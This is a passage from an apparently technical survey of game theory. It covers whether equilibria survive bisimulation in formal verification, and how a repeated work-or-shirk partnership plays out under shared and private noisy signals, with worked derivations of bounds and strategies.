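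One of their conditions applies when several states in one system correspond to a single state in the other. Whichever actions a player chooses at the several states, one of her actions at the single state must match them all. The example violates this condition because player 3 can name player 2 at *s* and player 1 at *s*′ in the larger system, but none of her actions at the single corresponding state in the smaller system matches both.

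Belardinelli and colleagues prove that their equivalence preserves a part of Strategy Logic, a language that can express Nash equilibrium because it can refer to strategies directly. They use the equivalence to give a new proof that removing an action that is always worse than another does not change a game's Nash equilibria. However, fewer systems count as equivalent under this equivalence, so software can merge fewer states.

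### Subgame perfection

Gutierrez and colleagues report that state-based strategies cause the same problem for subgame-perfect equilibria, but they do not give a separate example. Whether their original example is enough depends on how subgame perfection is defined. Two combinations of first actions by players 1 and 2 lead to *s*, and players who see only states cannot tell them apart, so no proper subgame begins at *s*. The same is true at *s*′. The equilibrium in the larger system is therefore subgame-perfect if the definition considers only proper subgames, while the smaller system has no equilibrium at all.

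No profile without randomness passes the every-history test in either system, because once play has reached the second round, either player 3 would gain by changing her guess or the player she named would gain by changing his action. The example therefore shows nothing about existence under this test.

A variation on the left-right game shows that two equivalent descriptions of a system can have different equilibria. One description has separate states for a breach by player 1 alone and a breach by player 3 alone. The two states have the same label, and each answer by player 2 has the same consequences in both. Two bystanders also play matching pennies in the first round, with payoffs that count only if someone breaks the agreement. With separate states, keeping the agreement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome, because player 2 can punish whoever broke the agreement and is indifferent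 between her answers. If the states are merged, then in every pure strategy profile where players 1 and 3 keep the agreement, one of them gains by breaking it. In every pure profile where someone breaks it, one of the bystanders gains by switching between heads and tails. The merged system therefore has no pure equilibrium, subgame perfect or otherwise.

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that bisimilar systems satisfy the same Strategy Logic formulas if strategies are move-based or property-based. Since Strategy Logic can express subgame perfection, bisimulation also preserves subgame-perfect equilibria for both types of strategy when the goals are in temporal logic.

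Bruyère and colleagues still used state-based strategies in 2026. In their games, however, the states visited reveal every move, because only one player moves at each vertex and chooses the next vertex directly.

### Imperfect information

There appears to be no general theorem about which equilibria carry over between bisimilar systems when different players can distinguish different states. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) comes close. It defines a bisimulation for players with imperfect information and imperfect recall, and proves that it preserves formulas of ATL*, a logic about what groups of players can force. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) studies how bisimilarity relates to satisfying the same formulas in a simpler version of that logic. But ATL* cannot express Nash equilibrium, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out,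 so these results do not establish which equilibria carry over. Their review describes Strategy Logic with imperfect information but does not discuss bisimilarity.

### Which convention to choose

Whether equilibria carry over matters in practice because engineers replace parts of systems. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) notes that with state-based strategies, replacing a component with an equivalent one can change what happens in equilibrium. A strategy for the old component may not even be valid for the new one. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore use move-based strategies in EVE, their software for finding equilibria.

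That choice makes the software's answers independent of how one writes the system down, but it assumes that every player sees every action. This would be wrong for Bouyer's wireless network, where each device learns only the overall load. Property-based strategies don't depend on the description either, yet they give the opposite answer in the example. So a model can treat bisimilar systems alike and still describe the players incorrectly.

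Whether player 3 should be able to use the difference between *s* and *s*′ depends on what the players can observe. If the states are two copies of the same routine in a program, and no player can see which copy is running, the difference comes only from how someone wrote the program, so player 3 should not be able to use it. But if a warning light is on at *s* and off at *s*′, and player 3 can see it, the equilibrium is genuine and the labels are wrong because they omit the light. Once the labels include it, the two states are no longer bisimilar, and software that merges only bisimilar states will keep them separate.

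If only some players can see the light, a shared label gives the others too much information. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) instead specifies, for each player, which states she cannot tell apart. This is more precise but makes games harder to solve. In two-player games where one player tries to reach a target, deciding whether she can force a win takes polynomial time with perfect information but is EXPTIME-complete with imperfect information.

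## A repeated partnership with a shared noisy signal

Economists study imperfect monitoring mainly in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice every round and can later reward or punish what happened in earlier rounds. In the simplest of these games, all players see the same signal, but each player alone knows her own past moves, so the game has no proper subgames.

### The partnership

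The standard example, which Mailath also uses, has two partners who each decide whether to work or shirk. Working costs a partner 4 and produces 6. Shirking costs and produces nothing. They share the output equally, which gives these payoffs:

| | Partner 2 works | Partner 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Shirking earns a partner 1 more than working, whatever the other does. If the partners met only once, both would shirk and get 0, although each would get 2 if both worked.

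In the repeated version, the partners see whether their joint result is good or bad, but not each other's choices. The result is good with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.5 if one shirks, and *r* if both shirk, where *r* < 0.9. The payoffs in the table are now averages. A partner who works gets 2.75 after a good result and −4.75 after a bad one, which averages 2 if the other works and −1 if he shirks. Her income depends only on her own choice and the result, so she learns no more about his choice from her income than from the result.

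The partnership never ends, but a payoff in the next round is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient partners. Multiplying the sum of discounted payoffs by 1 − *d* puts it on the scale of a single round, so a payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2.

### Why no proper subgame begins

After the first round, partner 1 knows the result and her own choice but not partner 2's choice, because either result can follow any pair of choices. Her information set therefore contains more than one history, so no subgame can start there. The same is true of partner 2, and every further round adds another hidden move for each of them. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, likewise note that such games lack well-defined subgames because each player's actions are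 hidden from the others.

The whole game is the only subgame, so the subgame test removes no Nash equilibrium. Suppose that both partners plan to work until the first bad result and then shirk for ever, and that this is an equilibrium. Now suppose partner 1 also plans to work for ever afterwards if she ever shirks before a bad result. This would be foolish, because she would keep working after partner 2 had stopped. But she never shirks before a bad result, so the new profile is still a Nash equilibrium and passes the subgame test. Player 1's plan to choose *a* regardless in Bouyer's game had the same flaw.

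### Perfect public equilibrium

The usual remedy is to consider only public strategies, in which each partner's choice depends on past results and not on her own past moves. A perfect public equilibrium is a profile of public strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game after every possible sequence of results, or public history. The signals-only convention would allow exactly these strategies, but here the partners remember their own moves and don't use them.

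If partner 2 uses a public strategy, partner 1's past actions affect partner 2's future choices only through the results, which both partners know. Play after a public history can therefore be tested as if it were a subgame, and it has the same form as the original game. Mailath and Morris (2006) call this requirement the natural notion of sequential rationality for public strategies and say it is relatively easy to check.

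Under the definition, a partner can deviate to any plan, including one that depends on her own past moves. Mailath explains that allowing such plans makes no difference, because a player who faces public strategies always has a public strategy among her best replies. It is also enough to check that no partner gains by changing one choice after one public history and then returning to the original plan.

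For public strategies, this condition is equivalent to the every-history test. Two histories with the same results differ only in hidden moves, which do not affect future payoffs or the partners' plans. The inequality therefore holds at both histories or at neither. In hidden matching pennies, by contrast, the hidden pick did affect future payoffs.

Noise also makes every Nash equilibrium in public strategies a perfect public equilibrium. Both results are always possible, so every public history occurs with positive probability. If a partner's public strategy were not optimal after one of these histories, the partner could raise their expected payoff from the start by changing what they do after it. Unlike the incumbent in the entry game, partners who threaten to react to bad results will have to carry out the threat.

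### Shirking for ever after one bad result

Suppose that the partners work until the first bad result and then shirk for ever. Once they have begun to shirk, neither gains by working, because the other will shirk whatever happens. Let *V* be the value of the partnership while it lasts. It pays 2 now and survives the round with probability 0.9, so

*V* = 2(1 − *d*) + 0.9*dV*, which gives *V* = 2(1 − *d*)/(1 − 0.9*d*).

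A partner who shirks once gets 3 instead of 2, but the partnership then survives with probability only 0.5. She is willing to work if

0.4*dV* ≥ 1 − *d*.

Substituting for *V* gives 1.7*d* ≥ 1, so *d* must be at least about 0.588. More generally, if a good result has probability *p* when both work and *q* when one shirks, the condition is *d*(3*p* − 2*q*) ≥ 1. If the partners could see each other's choices, *d* would only need to be at least ⅓.

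More patient partners find it easier to resist shirking, but they also get less from this plan:

| Discount factor | Value to each partner |
|---|---|
| 0.588 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 |

The first bad result comes after ten rounds on average. The partners then shirk forever, and they mind this more the more patient they are.

In equilibrium nobody shirks before the first bad result, so both partners know it was bad luck. Bagwell's follower was in a similar position when he expected S and received the signal *c*, and he ignored the signal. The partners instead start shirking after the bad result, because each expects the other to shirk from then on, and shirking is the best reply whatever caused the result.

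Edward Green and Robert Porter introduced this idea in 1984 to explain price wars. In their model, firms in a cartel see the market price but not each other's output, and the price may fall because a firm has produced too much or because demand is weak. When the price falls below a certain level, the firms compete for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to colluding. Price wars break out from time to time even though no firm has cheated.

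### The limit of 1.75

A milder punishment would waste less, but some waste is unavoidable. Let *v* be the highest payoff in any perfect public equilibrium in which both partners always act alike and do not randomise. Such an equilibrium begins with both working. Let *g* be the value of continuing after a good result and *b* the value after a bad one, so that

*v* = 2(1 − *d*) + *d*(0.9*g* + 0.1*b*).

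Shirking gains 1 − *d* now and makes the bad result 0.4 more likely. To prevent it, the partners need

0.4*d*(*g* − *b*) ≥ 1 − *d*.

The first equation can also be written as *v* = 2(1 − *d*) + *dg* − 0.1*d*(*g* − *b*). By the second condition, the last term is at least 0.25(1 − *d*). Since *g* cannot exceed *v*, it follows that

*v* ≤ 1.75(1 − *d*) + *dv*, and so *v* ≤ 1.75.

The bound does not depend on the discount factor, so patience does not help. In units of one round's payoff, a bad result has to lower each partner's future payoff by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. Bad results occur 10 per cent of the time even if both work, so the expected loss is at least 0.25, which is the missing amount. In general, Mailath's bound is 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*).

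Letting the partners act differently from each other doesn't raise their average payoff. When both are supposed to work, each still needs to face a penalty of 2.5 after a bad result, so the same calculation limits the sum of their payoffs to 3.5.

Shirking for ever after any bad result reaches the limit only at *d* = 0.588, where the threat is just strong enough. More patient partners can reach it by using a lottery that both can see. After a bad result, they shirk for ever with probability (1 − *d*)/(0.7*d*) and otherwise carry on as if the result had been good. At *d* = 0.9 the probability is about 16 per cent, and the partnership is worth 1.75, compared with 1.05 without the lottery.

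Another forgiving plan is to work after a good result and shirk for one round after a bad one. If *r* is 0.2, this is an equilibrium only when *d* lies between about 0.67 and 0.77. Less patient partners would shirk even when the plan calls for work, while more patient ones would work even when it calls for shirking. The more patient partners would do so because working raises the probability of a good result, and thus of a return to cooperation, from 0.2 to 0.5.

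### Promised payoffs

The derivation of the limit used the partners' future payoffs after each result without specifying their future actions. In 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti turned this approach into a general method for finding the set of payoffs that equilibria can produce, treating the future as a promised payoff.

A pair of payoffs is decomposable on a set *W* of possible promises if there are actions for the current round, and a promise from *W* after each signal, that meet two conditions. First, the pair equals the current payoffs weighted by 1 − *d* plus the average promise weighted by *d*. Second, no player gains by changing her current action, given how the change would affect the signal and therefore the promise. If every member of *W* is decomposable on *W*, then every member is a payoff pair of some perfect public equilibrium, because the players can keep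 each promise by making further promises from *W*. The set of all such equilibrium payoffs is the largest bounded set whose members are all decomposable on it.

In the partnership, let *W* be the set of payoffs from 0 to 1.75, with both partners receiving the same payoff. If both shirk now, the promise need not depend on the result, and their payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.75*d*. If both work, the promises must differ by at least (1 − *d*)/(0.4*d*). Working then yields payoffs from 4.25(1 − *d*), with the lowest promises that satisfy this condition, to 1.75, with the highest. The two ranges together cover *W* if 1.75*d* ≥ 4.25(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* is at least about 0.71. For such *d*, every payoff from 0 to 1.75 is an equilibrium payoff, and no lottery is needed.

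At *d* = 0.9, the partners can follow a simple rule. They work whenever the current promise is at least 0.425 and otherwise shirk:

| Current promise | Both partners | Promise after a good result | Promise after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | Work | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| 1.00 | Work | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | Shirk | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A run of bad results reduces the promise until the partners have to shirk. While they shirk, it grows until they can work again. If it ever reaches exactly 0, they shirk for ever.

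### When results point to the culprit

The partners lose 0.25 because a bad result has to hurt both of them. The probability of a bad result rises from 0.1 to 0.5 if either partner shirks, so, as in the left-right game, nobody can tell from the result which one did.

Suppose there are three possible results: good, bad in a way that points to partner 1, and bad in a way that points to partner 2.

| | Good | Points to partner 1 | Points to partner 2 |
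|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The partners can now shift future payoffs from the suspect to the other partner, for example by letting the other partner shirk more often later. If the transfer is worth *x*, shirking raises partner 1's probability of losing *x* by 0.35 and her probability of gaining *x* by 0.05. Her expected loss is 0.3*x*, so an *x* of 3⅓ is enough to deter her. When both work, the transfers cancel on average and reduce the total payoff by almost nothing if the partners are patient.

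Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general result of this kind in 1994. It is a folk theorem, which is a result showing that patient players can achieve almost any payoffs in a repeated game, provided the payoffs are feasible and each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on her.

The theorem requires signals that identify deviations well enough. Individual full rank means that a player's actions lead to linearly independent probability distributions over signals, so that no action can be disguised as a mixture of others. Pairwise full rank concerns two players *i* and *j*. One lists the distributions that each of player *i*'s actions would produce and those that each of player *j*'s would produce, with everyone else's behaviour fixed. The matrix with these rows must have rank

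|*A*ᵢ| + |*A*ⱼ| − 1,

where |*A*ᵢ| is the number of player *i*'s actions. The 1 comes off because the distribution without a deviation is counted twice. With two actions each, the rank must be 3. The table above meets this condition, but a signal with only two values never can.

In 1986, Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin gave an example of a partnership in which the signal takes two values and the equilibria fall short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the partners are. *Private Strategy and Efficiency* studies a version with finitely many actions, where the same is true of all perfect public equilibria.

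The loss may be much larger than 0.25. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) consider a case where the probability of a good result is 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. With the partnership's payoffs, each partner must then lose 10 after a bad result, and the limit falls from 1.75 to 1.

Randomising helps a little in this case. If one partner works, the other's shirking raises the probability of a bad result only from 0.1 to 0.2, but if one partner shirks, the other's shirking raises it from 0.2 to 0.9. Occasional shirking therefore makes bad results more informative. If each partner shirks about 5 per cent of the time, they lose about 0.15 in output, but the expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.81. Each gets about 1.04, the most that patient partners can achieve on average with public strategies.

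### How patience and precision trade off

In the folk theorem, the players become more patient while the signal stays fixed. In practice, both may vary. Partners who meet more often discount less between meetings, but they also learn less from each result.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that covers every Nash equilibrium, including those in which players use their own past moves or see private signals:

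gain from deviating ≤ √(*d*/(1 − *d*) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later rounds discounted. A deviation's detectability is the sum, over all signals, of the squared change it causes in each signal's probability divided by that signal's original probability. For a partner who shirks when both should work, it is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1, or about 1.78.

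Suppose that both partners work for a discounted share *c* of the time and both shirk for the rest. A partner who instead always shirks gains *c*, the detectability is 1.78*c*, and the variance is 4*c*(1 − *c*). The inequality requires 1 − *c* to be at least (1 − *d*)/(7.11*d*). If *d* is below about 0.12, the partners cannot work at all. At *d* = 0.9, they must shirk at least 1.6 per cent of the time, so each gets at most 1.97. The limit of 1.75 for perfect public equilibria is much tighter because it reflects the fact that nobody knows who shirked, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's inequality measures only how much information there is.

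The possible equilibria depend mainly on the ratio of detectability to 1 − *d*. If it is very small, play must on average be close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. If it is large enough, and each player's action produces its own independent public signal, patient players can achieve nearly all the payoffs that improve on one-round equilibria. Meeting twice as often roughly halves 1 − *d*, but the partners gain nothing if it also halves the information in each result.

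Pai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for large groups, where one person barely affects the signal. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and no player can change the probability of any set of signals by more than γ, a player can gain at most γ*d*/(1 − *d*) in the current round by deviating after any public history of a perfect public equilibrium. With many players and a noisy aggregate signal, γ is close to 0, so players behave almost as if each round were the last. A version of the result also holds when strategies depend on players' own past moves.

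### Waiting for more evidence

The partners could also collect evidence over many rounds before they punish anyone. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, develop this idea for players who have agreed to randomise with set probabilities. Everyone sees who took each action but not the probabilities behind it, so they can't be sure whether a player is keeping to the agreement.

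In each round of their first method, the players estimate from past frequencies how likely the observed action was, divide this by the agreed probability, and multiply a running product by the ratio. Once the product passes a threshold, they punish for ever. They can set the threshold to keep the probability of ever punishing an innocent player below any chosen level. This gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only against deviators who switch to one fixed set of probabilities. It is not subgame perfect, because a player with a long clean record can cheat for a long time before the product rises.

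The second method splits the game into blocks of equal length, compares frequencies with the agreement at the end of each block and then discards them, so a clean record from earlier blocks no longer protects anyone. Capitaine and colleagues show that the result is approximately subgame perfect against all deviations, after histories that are likely to occur. However, this method loses the guarantee that false alarms will remain rare forever.

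These are approximate equilibria, in which players ignore small gains. In the partnership, the argument for the limit of 1.75 would then fail. Shirking once adds only 1 − *d* to a partner's payoff, or 0.01 when *d* is 0.99. If partners ignore gains of that size, the plan only needs to deter persistent shirking, which is much easier to distinguish from bad luck than a single act is.

### Using one's own past moves

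The restriction to public strategies matters only if somebody randomises or if some signals rule out certain actions. Otherwise players can work out their own past moves from the plan and the signals, as under the signals-only convention. But a player who has randomised knows the outcome, which is not in the public record.

*Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) shows how players can exploit this, even in a game that lasts only two rounds. In its first example, described here with numbers, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. If they pick the same number, both get 0. Otherwise, the player whose number is one ahead gets 2 and the other gets 1, where 1 counts as one ahead of 3. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to pick each number with probability ⅓, which gives each of them 1 on average.

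In a perfect public equilibrium of the two-round game, the players must play this equilibrium in the last round after every signal, so they must also play it in the first. Each player gets 2 in total. The result would be the same if they saw each other's first-round choice.

Now suppose the players learn from the signal only that their first numbers were different. Each then repeats her own number. A player who picked 1 knows that the other picked 2 or 3, with equal probability, and that the other will repeat that number. Repeating 1 earns her a payoff of 1 against 2 and a payoff of 2 against 3, or 1.5 on average. Switching to 2 would earn 0.5 on average, and switching to 3 would earn 1. So repeating is best, and each player gets 2.5 in total. Each of the two other possible signals rules out a different set of pairs. After either one, the players shift their numbers by prescribed steps that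 again guarantee different numbers.

Neither player could follow this plan under the signals-only convention, because it requires her to repeat a number she would not remember. The plan also depends on her not knowing the other player's number. If she knew it, she would pick the one ahead of it. The less informative signal therefore makes both players better off, whereas in perfect public equilibria, less informative signals never allow better outcomes.

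The profile is a sequential equilibrium, but it fails the every-history test because, at any actual history after the first round, each player is about to pick a particular number and one of them would gain by switching. The equilibrium in which they randomise afresh in both rounds passes the test.

### Punishing without knowing it

In the second example of Mailath and colleagues, a player's memory of her own random choice lets her punish a deviation that she has not noticed. The payoffs in each of two rounds are:

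| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *c*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 11, 0 | 11, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

In the only equilibrium of a single round, player 1 chooses A or B and player 2 chooses *a* or *b*, each with probability ½. Both get 3. They would prefer C with *c* or *c*′, which gives each 10, but player 1 could then get 11 by switching to B.

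Between the rounds, both players see one of two signals. Each signal has probability ½ unless player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses *c* or *c*′. In that case, *c* always produces the first signal and *c*′ always produces the second.

In the first round, player 1 chooses C and player 2 tosses a coin to choose between *c* and *c*′. In the second round, player 2 chooses *b* if the signal matches her first choice, and *a* otherwise. If player 1 chose C, the signal matches half the time, so to him she appears to choose *a* or *b* at random, and he also chooses A or B at random. Each player gets 13 in total.

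If player 1 deviates to B, the signal is certain to match and player 2 will then choose *b*. Player 1 can then get at most 1 in the second round instead of 3, so he loses 2 to gain 1. Player 2 never detects the deviation, because a match happens half the time anyway and she thinks player 1 is still randomising. In a perfect public equilibrium, each player gets only 6 in total.

This equilibrium still exists after a small change in either the payoffs or the signal probabilities alone, but after almost any small change in both, the perfect public equilibrium is the only sequential equilibrium.

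In a third example, three players see how many of them cooperated in the first round but not who did. If player 3 fails to cooperate, player 1 suspects player 2 and player 2 suspects player 1. They therefore expect different things to happen next, and their resulting choices hurt player 3 more than any equilibrium of the single round could. Uncertainty about who deviated sustains cooperation here, although it destroyed the agreement in the left-right game.

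### Shirking to test a partner

Players in the partnership can also benefit from basing their choices on their own past moves. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) constructs an equilibrium for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each player's strategy has two states and her best reply does not depend on the other player's state. A strategy of this type works well with the probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for which public strategies did badly.

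Each partner is either friendly or hostile, and both start out friendly. A friendly partner shirks with a small probability *s* and otherwise works. If she shirks and the result is bad, she becomes hostile; otherwise she stays friendly. A hostile partner always shirks, and after each good result she becomes friendly again with probability *s*.

She tests her partner by shirking. When she shirks, a bad result has probability 0.2 if he works and 0.9 if he shirks, so it is strong evidence that he shirked. When she works, a bad result is weak evidence, and she ignores it. She could not do this with a public strategy, which must respond to a bad result the same way whether she worked or shirked.

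Let *F* be partner 2's payoff when partner 1 is friendly and *H* his payoff when she is hostile. By shirking, he gains 1 − *d* now. If she is friendly, this raises the probability that she becomes hostile by 0.7*s*. If she is hostile, it lowers the probability that she becomes friendly by the same amount. In both cases he is indifferent between working and shirking if

0.7*ds*(*F* − *H*) = 1 − *d*.

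He therefore doesn't need to know which state she is in, and is willing to follow the same strategy himself. Working out the payoffs gives

*F* = 2 − 3*s* − 0.2/0.7 and *H* = 0.1/0.7.

At *d* = 0.99, *s* is just under 1 per cent and *F* is about 1.69. Public strategies can achieve at most 1.04. At *d* = 0.9, the partners have to test each other about 14 per cent of the time, and *F* falls to 1.30. When *d* is below about 0.87, no *s* satisfies the condition.

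This profile passes the every-history test even though the partners use private information. Each partner's plan is a best reply whatever state the other is in, so it is a best reply at every history, including those she cannot identify. By contrast, the plans of the players who repeated their numbers were best replies only on average.

The advantage depends on the signal. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a bad result after one's own shirking is weaker evidence, and the expected penalty would be at least 1 per round instead of 0.25, so the partners would do better to stay with public strategies. If each player's action produces its own independent signal, a player's own choice doesn't affect what she learns about the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that public strategies can then produce all the Nash equilibrium outcomes, provided that every signal is always possible.

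*Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) proves that players lose nothing by using only public strategies if each may draw one complete public plan at random before the game begins. As in the guessing game, a mixed strategy of this kind lets a player's later moves depend on her own earlier ones, just as remembering them would.

### If nobody knows the exact discount factor

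The testing strategy requires the partners to know *d* precisely. If *d* is 0.99, they must shirk about 0.9 per cent of the time, and if it is 0.98, about 1.9 per cent. If they test at the lower rate when *d* is 0.98, each would rather shirk than work.

Cavounidis and colleagues ask which equilibria avoid this problem. They call a profile a Blackwell equilibrium if it is an equilibrium for every discount factor above some threshold. Shirking forever after the first bad result qualifies, since it is an equilibrium for every *d* above 0.588. Shirking for one round does not qualify if *r* is 0.2, because it is no longer an equilibrium when *d* is above 0.77.

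No partner can randomise between working and shirking in a Blackwell equilibrium. To be willing to do so, she would need the two choices to be equally good for a whole range of discount factors. The difference between their payoffs, before multiplying by 1 − *d*, has the form

−1 + *k*₁*d* + *k*₂*d*² + …

where −1 is what she loses in the current round by working, and each *k* is the expected effect on a later round. A power series can equal zero throughout an interval only if all its coefficients are zero, and the first is −1. The argument excludes the testing strategy, as well as the occasional shirking that raised the public payoff from 1 to 1.04.

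Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, in almost all games without a public lottery, players in any perfect public equilibrium can randomise only when they are playing an equilibrium of the single round. A folk theorem still holds, although for a somewhat smaller set of payoffs, if the signals satisfy pairwise full rank whenever nobody randomises and meet a milder technical condition. Partners whose results indicate who deviated can therefore cooperate almost fully without knowing exactly how patient they are.

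## The same partnership when each partner sees a different signal

The partners in the last section could react together to a bad result because both saw it. Now suppose each partner receives only a private signal about the other's work. The economist George Stigler described a situation of this kind in 1964, in which members of a cartel may secretly cut their prices and each firm sees only its own sales.

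The payoffs from working and shirking are the same as before. After each round, each partner privately sees a good or bad signal about the other's choice. Each signal is wrong with probability *e* < ½, and the two errors are independent. Partners again learn nothing from their income beyond the signal. For example, if *e* is 0.1, a partner who works gets 2.375 after a good signal and −1.375 after a bad one, and shirking adds 1 to either amount.

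As with the shared signal, no proper subgame begins after the first round, so subgame perfection requires only a Nash equilibrium. With private signals, even a Nash equilibrium in which the partners do any work is hard to find.

### Why permanent punishment fails

If the partners could see each other's choices, working until somebody shirked and then shirking for ever would be an equilibrium whenever *d* is at least ⅓. The counterpart with private signals, in which each partner works until their first bad signal and then shirks for ever, is never an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor and however rare the errors are.

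Suppose that both partners follow the plan and partner 1 sees a bad signal in the first round. She knows the signal is wrong because partner 2 was certain to work. Since the errors are independent, she still believes that he saw a good signal with probability 1 − *e*, in which case he will work in the second round. She would believe the same after a good signal, yet the plan requires her to work after a good signal and shirk after a bad one.

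If she is patient, she should work after both. Let μ be the probability that partner 2 is still working. If she shirks from now on, she gets 3 in every round until he sees a bad signal. This is worth

*S* = 3(1 − *d*)/(1 − *de*)

if he is still working, and 0 if he has stopped. If she works once more before she starts to shirk, she gives up 1 in the current round, but the probability that a working partner continues rises from *e* to 1 − *e*. Working once more is better if

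*d*μ(1 − 2*e*)*S* > 1 − *d*, which simplifies to 3*d*μ(1 − 2*e*) > 1 − *de*.

After the first round, μ is 1 − *e*. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the condition holds if *d* is above about 0.44. Less patient partners would rather shirk even after a good signal, so the plan fails for them too. At *d* = 0.9, working once more is worth 0.41 to her, compared with 0.30 for shirking at once.

As *e* goes to zero, the condition becomes *d* > ⅓, which is almost exactly the condition for the threat to deter shirking when moves are visible. So if partners are patient enough for the threat to deter them, they are also patient enough to prefer not to carry it out.

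If partner 1 ignores her first bad signal, partner 2 can shirk in the first round and gain 1 without losing anything later, so the partners cannot just agree to be forgiving either. Hitoshi Matsushima generalised this argument in 1991. He showed that when signals are independent, players must play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round if they do not randomise and always act the same way when they have the same beliefs about the others. In the partnership, this means that both partners always shirk.

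The partners started to punish together when they shared a signal, but with private signals, a partner who starts to punish probably does so alone. Her shirking will then probably lead the other to stop working too.

### Signals that are almost public

The problem is less severe if the partners' signals nearly always agree. The shared result from the last section is good with probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.5 if one shirks and 0.2 if both shirk. Suppose each partner privately misreads it one time in a thousand. If partner 1 reads the first result as bad, she is 99 per cent sure that partner 2 did too, so shirking is her best choice.

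Even so, shirking forever after one bad result is not an equilibrium at *d* = 0.9. Suppose that partner 1 starts to shirk and then reads eight good results in a row. Each good result is 2.5 times as likely when partner 2 is still working as when he has also stopped. The probability that he never saw the first bad result therefore rises from 1 per cent to about 94 per cent, and she should go back to work. If misreadings are rarer, she needs a longer run of good results to change her mind, but such a run can always happen.

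Mailath and Morris (2002) show in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring* that permanent punishment often fails in this way in games arbitrarily close to one with a public signal. Equilibria that depend only on a limited number of recent signals are safer, because the players can be nearly certain they have all seen the same recent signals. For example, the plan of shirking for one round after a bad result depends only on the latest result, so at discount factors for which it works with a shared signal, it still works if misreadings are rare enough.

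### Making the partner's beliefs irrelevant

With independent errors, a partner cannot be nearly certain of what the other has seen. One solution is to choose plans for which this uncertainty doesn't matter, as in Kandori and Obara's equilibrium with friendly and hostile partners.

Suppose each partner is in one of two states, working or shirking, and acts accordingly. A working partner who sees a bad signal switches to shirking with probability *x*, and a shirking partner who sees a good signal switches back with the same probability. Otherwise the state stays the same. If *x* were 1, this would be tit-for-tat, in which each player copies what the other appears to have done last.

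Let *F* be partner 2's payoff when partner 1 is in the working state and *H* his payoff when she is in the shirking state. He should be indifferent between working and shirking in both cases, which gives four equations:

| Partner 1's state | Partner 2 works | Partner 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Working** | *F* = 2(1 − *d*) + *d*[*F* − *ex*(*F* − *H*)] | *F* = 3(1 − *d*) + *d*[*F* − (1 − *e*)*x*(*F* − *H*)] |
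| **Shirking** | *H* = −(1 − *d*) + *d*[*H* + (1 − *e*)*x*(*F* − *H*)] | *H* = *d*[*H* + *ex*(*F* − *H*)] |

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the same condition in both rows:

(1 − 2*e*)*dx*(*F* − *H*) = 1 − *d*.

As in Kandori and Obara's equilibrium, the gain from shirking now equals the expected loss later. Putting this condition back into the equations gives

*F* = 2 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), *H* = *e*/(1 − 2*e*) and *x* = (1 − *d*)/(*d*(2 − 6*e*)).

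If *e* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, *F* is 1.875, *H* is 0.125 and *x* is 0.1/1.26, or about 0.079, so a partner forgives about 12 of every 13 bad signals. Since *x* is a probability, the construction works only if *e* is below ⅓ and *d* is at least 1/(3 − 6*e*), which is about 0.42 when *e* is 0.1.

If both partners start in the working state, each expects a payoff of 1.875. A false signal eventually makes one of them stop working, after about 63 rounds on average. In the long run they shirk as often as they work, because the rules for leaving the two states mirror each other. This lowers their payoffs only slightly, since they heavily discount rounds so far away. More patient partners use a smaller *x*, which delays the shirking, so *F* does not depend on *d*.

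A partner's payoff depends on the other's starting state and not on her own. It is also an equilibrium for partner 1 to start in the working state and partner 2 in the shirking state, which gives her 0.125 and him 1.875. By randomising over their starting states, the partners can reach any pair of payoffs between 0.125 and 1.875.

In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (1999) proved that if players are patient and their private signals accurate enough, they can achieve any feasible payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that give each player at least what she could secure alone. Their proof uses plans with a finite number of states and random switching. Michele Piccione independently found equilibria of the same type.

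### Passing the every-history test

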